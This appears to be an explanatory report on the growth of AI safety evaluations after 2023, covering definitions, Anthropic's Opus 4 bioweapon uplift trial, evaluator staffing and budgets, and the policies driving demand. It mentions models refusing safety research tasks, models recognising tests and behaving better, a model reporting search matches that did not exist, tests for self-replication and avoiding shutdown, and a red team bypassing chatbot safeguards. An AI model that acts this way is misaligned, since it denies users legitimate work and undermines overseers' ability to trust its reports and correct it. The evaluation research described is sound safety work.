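# The growth of AI safety evaluations work after 2023 and the dispute over whether it drew too many researchers

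## What safety evaluations are and how they differ from mitigation research

An AI safety evaluation, or eval, is a systematic measurement of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Developers, governments and outside testers use evaluations to judge how much risk a model poses. Mitigation research develops ways to lower that risk, by training models to behave well, building filters against misuse, monitoring models in use and securing them against theft. Evaluations work grew quickly from 2023 onwards, as governments set up testing institutes and companies tied release decisions to test results. Researchers began to argue over whether the growth had gone too far. Critics say evaluations took researchers who were needed for mitigation. Others answer that there are still too few good evaluations for the decisions that depend on them. Weighing these claims requires distinguishing evaluation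 from mitigation, and the boundary between them is not obvious.

Researchers were testing models for harm before this debate began. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) listed existing tests for gender and racial bias, truthfulness, toxicity and the copying of copyrighted text, and noted that very few evaluations addressed catastrophic risks. Such evaluations were starting to appear. ARC Evals, the Alignment Research Center's evaluations team, which later became METR, had tested GPT-4 and Claude before their wider release for the ability to spread copies of themselves.

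### The main terms

There are two broad kinds of safety evaluation. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could enable severe harm, for example by helping with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. An alignment evaluation tests how a model tends to behave, such as whether it deceives its users. A model can fail one and pass the other. For example, an obedient model may help a terrorist, while a disobedient one may not be capable enough to cause severe harm.

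CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from a Washington think tank, calls a capability dangerous only if it weakens a real constraint on a credible path to harm, so a high score on a difficult task is not enough by itself. Evaluators therefore have to specify who is attempting what, and which resources that person already has.

Alignment evaluations need a different set-up, because the tester wants to know what a model will do when it has the opportunity to misbehave. In *Investigating models for misalignment*, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a state body that tests advanced AI, put three Claude models to work as research assistants in a simulated AI company, gave them safety research that would constrain future models, and watched for sabotage. It found none, though two of the models often refused the tasks. The test's weakness was that the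 models, when asked, could still tell the alignment scenarios from ordinary work, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a figure from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal states linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made. The share was 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5.

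Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a model or its safeguards to find failures. Apollo Research, a third-party evaluator (an outside organisation that tests a developer's models), told the US standards agency NIST that red-teaming and benchmarking are different types of evaluation. Red-teamers try to show that a failure is possible, while benchmarking estimates how often a behaviour occurs by running a model on a set range of inputs. Auditing is broader because auditors also examine a company's governance and its compliance with rules.

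Elicitation means trying to bring out a model's full ability in a test, through prompting, tools or further training. Poor elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless. Shevlane and colleagues point out that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could significantly raise its performance. A low score is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, because the testers may have missed it.

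Mitigation research changes the model or the controls between it and its users. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model in two forms: Fable, which is open to anyone and has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, and Mythos, which organisations must apply to use. A test of the underlying model's knowledge of virology would give the same result for both, because the safeguards change who can reach that knowledge, not the knowledge itself. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic reworked the biology filter on an earlier Fable in August 2026, cutting the number of blocks by about 85% while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. That was mitigation work, although tuning a filter also requires measuring how often it blocks harmless requests.

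### A worked example: Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons

The results Anthropic published for its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 show a dangerous-capability evaluation from beginning to end. Anthropic had promised to apply stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, if a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A promise to take a specific protective step if a model reaches a specific capability is called an if-then commitment. The description of who might do what harm, and how AI would contribute, is called a threat model.

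Anthropic gave groups of 8–10 outside participants up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group, the human baseline, had only basic internet resources. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) explains that the internet is an attacker's easiest alternative, so the useful measure is how much a model improves on it. Other participants also had Claude, with extended reasoning and a research tool. Anthropic removed the model's safeguards so that refusals would not hide its full ability. It gave participants no hints on how to use these features, so the trial may understate what a practised user could get. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

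| Group | Average score | Uplift over internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70× |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53× |

Uplift is the assisted group's average divided by the baseline average. Anthropic considered the risk acceptable at an uplift of 2.8× or below and expected significant additional risk at 5× or above. Opus 4's uplift was in the acceptable range, but Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards because the score was too close to the 2.8× threshold to rule the capability out.

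The small group sizes support that caution, because a few points' difference in the averages would change the result a great deal. If the baseline average had been five points lower and the Opus 4 average five points higher, the uplift would have been 3.4×. The upper threshold, a fivefold uplift, was impossible to reach because with a baseline of 25% it would have required a score of 125%.

Anthropic's other evidence was mixed. On one of two long virology tasks, Opus 4 scored 0.83, above the 0.80 at which the company counts a capability as present. Expert red-teamers also saw substantially more risk in parts of the process. However, the model beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, far below the threshold of 27, and every participant in the planning trial made critical errors. Anthropic weighed all of this in making its decision. In the *Time* article *New Claude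 Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Perrigo described the decision as the first real test of the company's policy.

Someone who can write a good plan for a weapon may still be unable to build it. In 2024 Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot with eight people and saw no uplift from the model, though the protocols were basic and the internet-only participants did surprisingly well. CSIS reports a much larger laboratory trial, with 153 participants and models from mid-2025, which found no significant effect of AI on completing a multi-step process. In a separate study of written work, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. Written trials seem to measure help with planning but provide much weaker evidence of success in the laboratory. They are also rare. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift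 trials* (2025) compared seven companies that July and found that only Anthropic had reported a trial of this kind.

By September 2026, the threat model behind the Opus 4 trial no longer distinguished between Anthropic's strongest models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 treats both as having the capability that the company could not rule out in 2025. On a virology test where experts average 22%, Mythos 5.1 scored 58%. The company was now asking whether a model can replace the few world-leading specialists needed for a new weapon. To assess this, it used unpublished RNA-design tasks with a baseline of 57 skilled people, and relied heavily on the opinions of expert red-teamers.

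### Where measuring shades into mitigating

The Opus 4 trial was measurement and the safeguards that followed were mitigation. Much everyday work is harder to classify, such as red-teaming that leads the developer to fix the weaknesses found. Apollo Research classes red-teaming as evaluation. Anthropic's June 2026 account of its protections against biological misuse lists a bug bounty, which rewards people for finding ways round the safeguards, alongside the filters themselves. Both are partly right, since finding a weakness doesn't reduce risk until someone fixes it, but the search becomes part of the defence when a company has people ready to make the fixes. Those fixes also make the original tests less informative. Once a developer has patched ten known attacks, those ten reveal little about how the model would fare against an eleventh. Similarly, Apollo wants red-teamers to keep their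 methods from developers, who might otherwise work towards passing the test without fixing the underlying fault.

The same deception test can be used for both evaluation and mitigation research. Suppose one team writes a test to find out whether a model lies under pressure, and a second team later runs it before and after a new kind of training meant to reduce lying. The first team did evaluation, while the second is doing mitigation research that depends on the first team's test. Anthropic's regular behavioural audit can serve a similar purpose because it allows comparison between successive models. On overall misaligned behaviour, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 slightly worse than Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5. A test stops being useful for this purpose if anyone trains a model on it, which Shevlane and colleagues compare with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. They also warn that developers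 who never train on a test, but keep discarding models that fail it, may end up selecting for models that deceive well enough to pass.

Capability benchmarks are evaluations even if they increase risk overall. A public benchmark of skill in AI research, for example, can warn governments that AI may soon speed up its own development, but it also shows developers where to improve. Defenders of publication reply that the large companies already have internal benchmarks, so a public one adds more to public knowledge than to anyone's capabilities. That is plausible for general skills but less so for dangerous ones, where Shevlane and colleagues warn that others could train models on the test data. They suggest keeping some tests private, which also helps keep the results valid. In some of the computational biology tasks that Anthropic gave Opus 4, models could score very highly by searching the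 literature or recalling training data, without the reasoning that the tasks were meant to measure.

The most practical way to distinguish evaluation from mitigation is by what the work produces. Evaluation produces findings about a model, while mitigation produces a changed model, safeguard or procedure. One person may do both in the same week, so any count of "evaluations researchers" is less precise than it looks.

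### The original argument

Early advocates of safety evaluations expected them to help by influencing other people's decisions. Beth Barnes, who led ARC Evals, explained the reasoning in a 2023 talk. If somebody builds an AI system that threatens human survival, it will probably be because they wrongly thought it was safe, or because they knew the risk but expected a rival to do something dangerous anyway. A sufficiently good test prevents the mistake. If the test is also concrete enough for companies to agree in advance on what they will do when a model crosses a danger threshold, it eases the pressure to race, because each company knows that the others have accepted the same limit. Barnes hoped to gain about a year when models were already very capable, so that researchers could use them to work on alignment.

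Her team began with capabilities because the models of the day were too incompetent to be dangerous, so whether they would refuse to do harm hardly mattered. The team tested whether a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. In one subtask, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, one of the best public models at the time, searched a file, got a blank result and then summarized matches that did not exist.

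Barnes granted that such tests were expensive and relied on human judgement. The expense did not worry her, because a company that spends hundreds of millions on training a potentially catastrophic model can spend a few per cent of that on checking it. She was less comfortable with the objection that evaluators might advance dangerous capabilities. She answered that they would contribute little compared with the companies and the public, an argument that holds only while their contribution stays small.

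In May 2023 Shevlane and colleagues, 21 authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a range of universities and non-profits, proposed a governance design based on a similar idea. They listed nine dangerous capabilities, from cyber-offence to self-proliferation, and proposed using test results to inform decisions about training, release, public reporting and security. Their rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it was misused or misaligned. A developer that got a worrying result could study the cause, change the training method or train a weaker model. They called evaluation necessary but not sufficient, and warned that trusting it too much could lead companies to release risky models.

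Both arguments depend on something evaluators don't control. If developers ignore a bad result, or nobody uses the extra year for alignment research, most of the promised benefit is lost. In 2023, however, the more immediate problem was a shortage of people to run the tests. Barnes ended her talk by asking for applications. She said few people had applied because they assumed her team already had enough candidates.

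## Who hired evaluations researchers and how people entered the work

When Barnes asked for applications, very few organisations employed people to test AI models for catastrophic risks. By the end of 2023, the British government, several non-profits and the leading AI companies were recruiting for this work. The growth is easiest to follow in government, because budgets and some staff numbers are public, whereas companies disclose much less.

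### Britain's AI Security Institute

In June 2023 the technology investor Ian Hogarth joined Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology to chair a new AI taskforce. The department had roughly 1,500 civil servants but only one researcher with experience of frontier AI (the most advanced models), Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join in April. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said it aimed to build a team that could evaluate models itself, because otherwise AI companies would be assessing their own models.

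Hogarth measured the team by its members' combined years of experience in frontier AI, which rose from three in June to 50 in early September. His second progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce*, put the total at 150 years at the end of October and said the team's capacity had tripled. Ministers told Parliament that autumn that the taskforce had 14 researchers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*. Combined experience is a generous measure for such a small team, since one senior recruit can add as many years as several junior ones.

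The government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Hogarth (2024) counted 23 technical researchers in his third report, *AI Safety Institute*, and set a target of 50–60 by the end of 2024. Their combined experience had grown by only 18 years since November. Two prominent early recruits, David Krueger and Rumman Chowdhury, had left. Krueger, an alignment researcher at Cambridge, went back to academia after six months, and Chowdhury, announced as a research director in October, returned to her other projects.

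By May 2024 the AI Security Institute had more than 30 technical researchers. In its *Fourth progress report* (2024), Hogarth called them one of the largest safety evaluation teams in the world, which suggests how small the field still was.

| Date | Researchers or technical staff | Source |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | Frontier AI Taskforce |
| Autumn 2023 | 14 | Parallel Parliament |
| February 2024 | 23 | Hogarth |
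| May 2024 | More than 30 | AI Security Institute |
| 2026 | More than 100 | AI Security Institute |

*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, May 2026) reported that the AI Security Institute (AISI) had "roughly 100 employees", which would include administrators and policy staff. The institute itself counts more than 100 technical staff and lists its policy, operations and strategy teams separately. It is better placed to know, so its total staff is probably well above 100.

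Not all of the technical staff are evaluators. AISI also researches alignment, ways of controlling misaligned systems and how society can withstand AI misuse, and it is distributing more than £15 million in grants to outside researchers. In October 2026 it advertised eight openings. Two were in its "Risks" teams, which cover cyber and autonomous systems, and chemical and biological weapons. Two were under "Solutions", one in the alignment team and one in the red team. The other four were elsewhere in the institute, including in a team that studies AI's influence on people. Eight adverts are too few to estimate how the whole staff divides, but they show why counting all 100 technical staff as evaluators would give too high a figure, even if red-teaming counts as evaluation.

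The New York Times put the government's backing for AISI at £360 million. This must cover several years, because the institute receives £66 million a year. In October 2026 HM Treasury announced a further £120 million, nearly two years' funding at that rate (*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). The same package also put £295 million into biosecurity and cyber defence.

AISI spends most of its budget on things other than researchers' pay. The AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* (2026), a job advert from August, gives salary bands from £65,000 to £145,000. If 100 technical staff all earned the top rate, their salaries would total £14.5 million, less than a quarter of the annual funding. The rest has to cover costs such as policy and operations staff, pensions, grants and outside contractors. The budget can therefore grow a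 lot without a similar rise in the number of evaluators.

The £145,000 ceiling, which does not apply to senior leaders, departs from normal civil service pay. At the top level, staff receive a base salary of £74,605 and a technical allowance of £70,395. This total is far below what the companies offer. Hogarth said the hardest part of building the Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023 was persuading leading researchers to join. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," he wrote. According to The New York Times, many of the institute's staff turned down pay packages worth millions of dollars.

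Access to unreleased models also attracts researchers, and most universities and non-profits can't offer it. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing in April 2026, and it published its findings six days after the company announced the model.

AISI's leadership has changed as it has grown. Jade Leung joined from OpenAI in October 2023 and became chief technology officer. She stepped back from that role at the end of September 2026 because of personal circumstances, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). By the end of November the institute had two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, who signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) under that title.

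### The United States and other countries

The United States set up a counterpart inside NIST, also called the AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, a change announced in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. It has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

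FedScoop reported in July 2026 that the centre received $10 million for the fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two years. Members of Congress asking for more money noted in the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) that this came out of $55 million for all of NIST's AI research and measurement. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts the budget at about $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million government loan spread over two years. IFP estimated that even a limited version of the centre, running basic evaluations and writing baseline standards, would need $26 million a year.

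The American centre has about one-eighth of the budget of AISI, its British counterpart, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. AISI has £66 million, or about $88 million. A House bill sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte would give the American centre $20 million a year, though Obernolte expected it to need closer to $100 million, slightly more than AISI has.

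The centre has also struggled to keep leaders. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. Other staff have left, and the centre has stopped publishing its research. The United States has most of the leading AI companies, but its public testing body is much smaller and less stable than Britain's.

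Other countries copied the British model. The OECD policy database entry *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) lists institutes in the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore. The New York Times also lists Australia, China and India. Australia's institute opened in 2026, the year after Leung travelled there to meet government leaders. These lists are a poor guide to the number of evaluators, since even the British and American institutes have very different budgets.

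### Independent evaluators

Barnes's team began inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Paul Christiano had founded to work on alignment theory. ARC announced in September 2023 that the evaluations team would become a separate organisation, and the team took the name METR in December. ARC could then continue its theoretical research while METR raised money and hired for testing. In 2024 donors assembled by the Audacious Project, a philanthropic funding scheme, committed about $17 million to METR, more than the American government's centre received in a year. METR does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, which protects its independence but leaves it reliant on donors.

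Marius Hobbhahn and colleagues launched Apollo Research in the spring of 2023. They focused on deception, which few other evaluators covered. From the start, Apollo both tested models' behaviour and studied their inner workings, so anyone counting evaluations researchers has to decide whether to include the staff who did the latter.

The British taskforce named ARC Evals among its first partners in September 2023, to help assess risks just beyond the abilities of existing models before that autumn's AI summit. Apollo joined in October to work on loss of human control. By February 2024 the taskforce had become an institute with more than 20 partners. Several came from outside AI safety, such as the cybersecurity company Trail of Bits and the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific. A count based only on AI safety organisations would miss their staff, who already knew how to assess cyberattacks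 or biological threats and applied that knowledge to AI.

Newer firms sell evaluations as a service. EquiStamp builds and runs tests for other organisations under contract. Pattern Labs, one of AISI's partners in February 2024, specialises in testing models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. It later changed its name to Irregular and announced $80 million from investors in September 2025. Venture capitalists were never likely to fund theoretical alignment research, so it is hard to argue that evaluations took this money from mitigation. But these firms may take people from mitigation, since a security engineer at one of them could instead be protecting a developer's models from theft.

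### Teams inside the AI companies

OpenAI announced its Preparedness team in October 2023 and put Aleksander Madry, a machine-learning professor on leave from MIT, in charge. The team was to track catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that copy themselves. It also ran a public competition for ideas about how someone might misuse a model, offering $25,000 in credits for each of up to ten entries, and planned to look for recruits among the best entrants. When OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness in December 2025, the salary was $555,000 plus shares, compared with AISI's ceiling of £145,000, or about $195,000. Part of that gap reflects seniority, because OpenAI's post was for a senior leader and AISI's figure is the top of an ordinary pay scale, but the shares would widen it.

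Anthropic's Frontier Red Team grew out of work with biosecurity specialists. By July 2023 the company had spent more than 150 hours with them, studying how its models could help someone make a biological weapon. The team has since also tested models' skill in cyberattacks and autonomous work. People outside the team do much of the work, so a count of its staff would leave out, for example, the participants and graders in the Claude Opus 4 trial.

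Google DeepMind published a set of dangerous-capability evaluations in March 2024, covering persuasion, cybersecurity, self-proliferation and models' ability to reason about themselves. In May it published a framework for responding to the results. The company's main team on existential risk had one part for alignment and another for frontier safety, which developed and ran the dangerous-capability tests. The whole team grew by 39% in 2023 and another 37% in roughly the first half of 2024. These figures include alignment and interpretability researchers, so it is unclear how much of the growth came from evaluations.

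None of the three companies regularly publishes the size of its evaluations team. Job titles are little help in estimating it, because companies advertise similar work as preparedness, frontier risk assessment, red-teaming or evaluations infrastructure. Company hiring could be the largest part of the growth, but the evidence for it is the weakest.

### Ways into the work

People first entered evaluations work through informal routes, but funders and institutes soon created more deliberate ones. In November 2023 Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety research and now called Coefficient Giving, asked for proposals to build benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that can take actions such as running code or using a web browser. It wanted tests on tasks with real consequences, since existing benchmarks consisted mostly of questions and answers. Academics with no history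 in AI safety could apply, and building a good benchmark depended more on their skills than on having a view on alignment.

Bounties let people contribute to evaluations without taking a job. METR began paying outsiders for difficult agent tasks in December 2023. Contributors could propose a task, write it up and have other people try it. The AI Security Institute started its own bounty programme in November 2024, covering new dangerous-capability evaluations and agent scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools and lets it work through a task in steps.

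AISI had by then publicly released Inspect, its evaluation software. Before April 2024, a newcomer who wanted to test a model usually had to write the supporting code from scratch. With Inspect, the tester supplies a set of tasks, a procedure for the model to follow and a scoring method. Inspect then runs the model, gives it tools if needed and records the results. Another model can grade open-ended answers. In November 2024, AISI also released Inspect Evals, a collection of dozens of ready-made tests.

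Elicitation remained a problem with Inspect. One start-up designing evaluations found that Inspect's basic agent explored tasks too poorly to show what a model could do. METR's agent was better, but the start-up preferred Inspect to METR's testing software and lacked the staff to build a good agent of its own.

Training programmes began teaching evaluations. ARENA, a course that trains engineers for AI safety work, introduced a section on evaluating language models in 2024. MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with experienced mentors, offered projects with evaluators, including Hobbhahn. MATS has always covered other kinds of safety research too, so its total number of graduates is a poor measure of how many became evaluators.

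Hobbhahn did more than most to recruit for the field as a whole. He set out to "create a bigger evals field", following the example of Neel Nanda, whose tutorials and software had drawn many newcomers into mechanistic interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Hobbhahn wanted to produce similar materials for evaluations and offered to help find funding for people willing to spend a few months on them. Some of the growth therefore came from a deliberate campaign by people who thought the field was too small.

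Not every post AISI advertises requires a research background. Applicants for the programme manager job in its cyber and autonomous systems team needed to be fluent in frontier AI but did not have to be machine-learning researchers. Selection was still demanding, with a take-home exercise and four interviews. The successful candidate also needed security clearance, which normally requires having lived in Britain for the past five years. That requirement narrows the pool, because the field's specialists are heavily concentrated in California. In May 2024 AISI announced a San Francisco office, partly to reach them.

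### A surplus of applicants and a shortage of senior people

Barnes had too few applicants in early 2023, but in Apollo's first hiring round later that year, Hobbhahn found far more candidates who met a reasonable standard than the organisation could employ. He thought the applicants alone could have staffed a handful of new organisations. Many of the candidates could have joined leading software companies, and some already worked at them. Training programmes such as MATS and ARENA were also turning away people he considered capable.

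Hobbhahn estimated that across AI safety there were between two and 20 times as many suitable people as jobs. The lower figure counted only those who could contribute within a month of starting, and the higher one included people who would need up to half a year and good mentoring. He had no formal method and relied mostly on people he had interviewed or seen rejected elsewhere. He also acknowledged that, having just started an organisation, he was biased towards thinking more organisations were needed. Even so, a hiring manager has little reason to invent a surplus of good applicants, and the lower end of his range is modest.

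The British taskforce's difficulties are consistent with this because it was looking for different people. Hogarth wanted researchers with years of experience at the frontier, whom companies were paying very well to stay. Hobbhahn was describing candidates waiting for posts, who were mostly less experienced. He accepted that mentors were scarce and observed that many people who could mentor had full-time positions at large AI companies. An organisation could fill its junior posts easily and still spend months looking for a team leader.

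This bears on whether evaluations took people from mitigation. Hobbhahn argued that funding new organisations drew little from other safety work, because many of the people they employed would otherwise have had no safety job, and some would have gone to work on making AI more capable. That is convincing for a junior candidate whom every alignment team has rejected, but much less so for a senior researcher who was already running an alignment team.

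### Where the recruits came from

Some of the first taskforce researchers came from Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, all of which worked on reducing AI risk. Others came from DeepMind and Microsoft. The best-known people at AISI have quite varied backgrounds.

| Person | Earlier work | Role at the taskforce or AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | Led Google DeepMind's Scalable Alignment Team | Research director, now chief scientist |
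| Jade Leung | Led AI governance work at OpenAI | Chief technology officer until September 2026 |
| Rumman Chowdhury | Led a large public red-teaming event | Early adviser on social harms |
| Yarin Gal | Ran a machine-learning group at Oxford | Research director |
| Chris Summerfield | Professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford | Research director |
| Adam Beaumont | Chief AI officer at GCHQ, an intelligence agency | Interim director in 2025–26 |
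| Xander Davies | Studied at Harvard | Leads a red team |

Irving is the clearest example of someone leaving mitigation research. He is best known for debate, a proposed method of training AI in which two systems argue against each other to help a human judge questions too hard for the human to settle alone. When Hogarth began hiring, a potential recruit doubted that Hogarth would ever get "someone like Geoffrey Irving". Irving did join AISI, but he didn't necessarily give up alignment, since AISI now has an alignment team and funds outside alignment research. His move may have both shifted some of his time to evaluations and brought government money into mitigation.

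Christiano made a similar move in the United States, becoming head of AI safety at the American institute in April 2024. He had run OpenAI's language model alignment team before founding ARC. Barnes had also worked on alignment at OpenAI. The people who started and led evaluations organisations were often alignment researchers, probably because few others were thinking about catastrophic risks in 2023.

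Others were new to the field or came from neighbouring ones. Summerfield had worked with DeepMind since its early days, but his academic subject was the human brain. Beaumont came from intelligence, and Chowdhury was already testing models for social harms. Davies was 25 in May 2026 and had chosen the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. His team had recently got round the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The team passes such findings to the companies so that they can fix them, which makes it hard to argue that his job takes him away from mitigation.

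These names are a poor sample of the workforce, because organisations announce their most distinguished recruits and say little about the rest. AISI says only that its technical staff come from industry, academic and non-profit labs. It doesn't publish a breakdown by previous job, and neither do METR, Apollo or the companies. Even a full list of previous jobs wouldn't show what each person would have done if the evaluations post had not existed. We can reasonably guess for a few leaders, such as Irving, but there is no public information for most of the people who joined after 2023.

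## How policy created demand for evaluations

Barnes had hoped companies would agree in advance on what to do if a model crossed a danger threshold. Governments and companies began making such promises in autumn 2023, and someone then had to measure whether each new model had reached the threshold. Policy demand is the demand for evaluations that comes from laws, official plans and companies' public commitments rather than from researchers' own interests.

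Demand for evaluations usually develops in the same order. First, a rule or promise specifies a dangerous capability and the level at which it matters. Someone then has to design a test for that capability and run it on each new model. Governments and companies fund this work, and researchers move towards the risks for which there are now jobs and contracts.

The European Union created demand for evaluations through both regulation and funding. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025 to help developers comply, lists four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. That year the European Commission also invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, with a separate lot for each of the four risks, which gave research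 groups that wanted the money a good reason to work on one of them.

Policy demand for evaluations is different from the need for them, since rules can require tests that inform no decision and leave serious risks uncovered. Policies also differ in how much work they create for evaluators. Requiring outsiders to test every model creates a lot, while a promise to publish a safety policy may create very little.

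### Bletchley, the 2023 executive order and Seoul

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. On the second day, ten countries, the European Union and ten companies backed the statement on testing set out in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. China had supported the summit's general declaration the day before but did not back the testing statement. According to a UK government press release, governments accepted a role in seeing that external testing takes place, so that companies would no longer be the only judges of their own models. The governments also aimed to invest in public testing capacity.

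The statement had no legal force and did not specify a number of tests. It still mattered, because Britain and the United States both announced permanent institutes around the time of the summit, but the British taskforce had been hiring since June, so the summit gave international backing to a plan already under way.

President Biden had signed an executive order on AI three days before the testing statement. It required any company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations to report to the government on the training, the model's security and the results of its red-teaming. Until NIST produced guidance, companies were to report any tests they had done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, self-replication and the use of software to influence events. The reporting was mandatory, but the order left the testing to the developers.

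President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* recounts. There is no sign that testing fell afterwards, as it should have if the order had been the main source of demand. Anthropic published its Claude Opus 4 trial that May. The American government's testing centre, then called CAISI, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. This is only weak evidence that the order was unimportant, because it had lasted less than 15 months and the Commerce Department never finalised its regulation for regular reporting.

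At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies made more detailed promises. They agreed to define the thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, to explain how they would test for them, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also agreed to publish frameworks covering these points before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They promised to consider results from independent evaluators and governments only "as appropriate". Twelve companies had published a framework by March 2025, but several that made the promise at Seoul had not. The Seoul promises therefore spread self-testing to more companies but did much less to create work for outside evaluators.

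### Companies' own frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published if-then commitments by the time of the Seoul summit. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy came first, in September 2023. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed in December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework a few days before the summit.

These documents created a recurring need for tests by tying them to growth in a model's effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in training methods. The original versions called for tests after every twofold increase at OpenAI, every fourfold increase at Anthropic and roughly every sixfold increase at Google DeepMind. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also planned to test every three months or so, since better prompting and tools can make a model more capable without new pre-training. All three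 companies have since revised their frameworks.

Under OpenAI's original framework, the company scored each model as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas, and could release it only if every score was medium or below once safeguards were in place. The company therefore needed to measure both what the model could do and how well the safeguards worked.

A company no longer needs to test for a threshold once it accepts that its models have crossed it. Anthropic now assumes that its strongest models can help a novice with a biological weapon, and its testers have moved to harder tasks that need more expert participants. An if-then commitment can therefore make evaluations more expensive as models improve, even if the number of tests stays the same.

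These frameworks mostly committed developers to testing their own models. The developer set the threshold, ran or commissioned the tests and decided what the results meant. Third-party evaluators could take part when a developer invited them, but the developer chose how much access and time to give them.

### Binding law in Europe and the American states

The EU AI Act made evaluation a legal duty for developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. Since August 2025, these developers have had to evaluate their models with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce the risks they find. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission can enforce these duties from August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15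 million, whichever is higher.

The Code of Practice requires developers to use outside evaluators, though the Act itself does not. The code has two main exceptions. A developer can do without outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception suggests that the drafters thought good evaluators might be hard to find. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a company that doesn't sign must still find another way to show that it complies with the Act.

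American states took a lighter approach. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 after a fierce argument over the bill's liability rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state legislators then put more emphasis on transparency. Bills in California, New York and Michigan proposed making large developers publish their safety protocols, including how they assess risks. The California and New York bills became law. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to apply from January 2027.

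Under California's SB 53, a large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains its thresholds and tests. When it releases a new model, it must summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks and say how far outside evaluators were involved, though the law does not require it to use any. The law sets no test of its own, but a company that breaks its published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This makes promises that were voluntary in 2023 partly enforceable.

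CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on regulation that centres on published safety frameworks, a fairly undemanding rule. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks and teams to carry them out, so the state laws probably created few new evaluations jobs there. The laws matter more for developers that had done little testing, and for any company that might otherwise abandon its promises under commercial pressure.

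### Vetting models after Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at cyberattacks. Until then the Trump administration had mostly tried to stop states from regulating AI. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes months in which officials dismissed national security concerns about AI, and a remarkable shift after the announcement.

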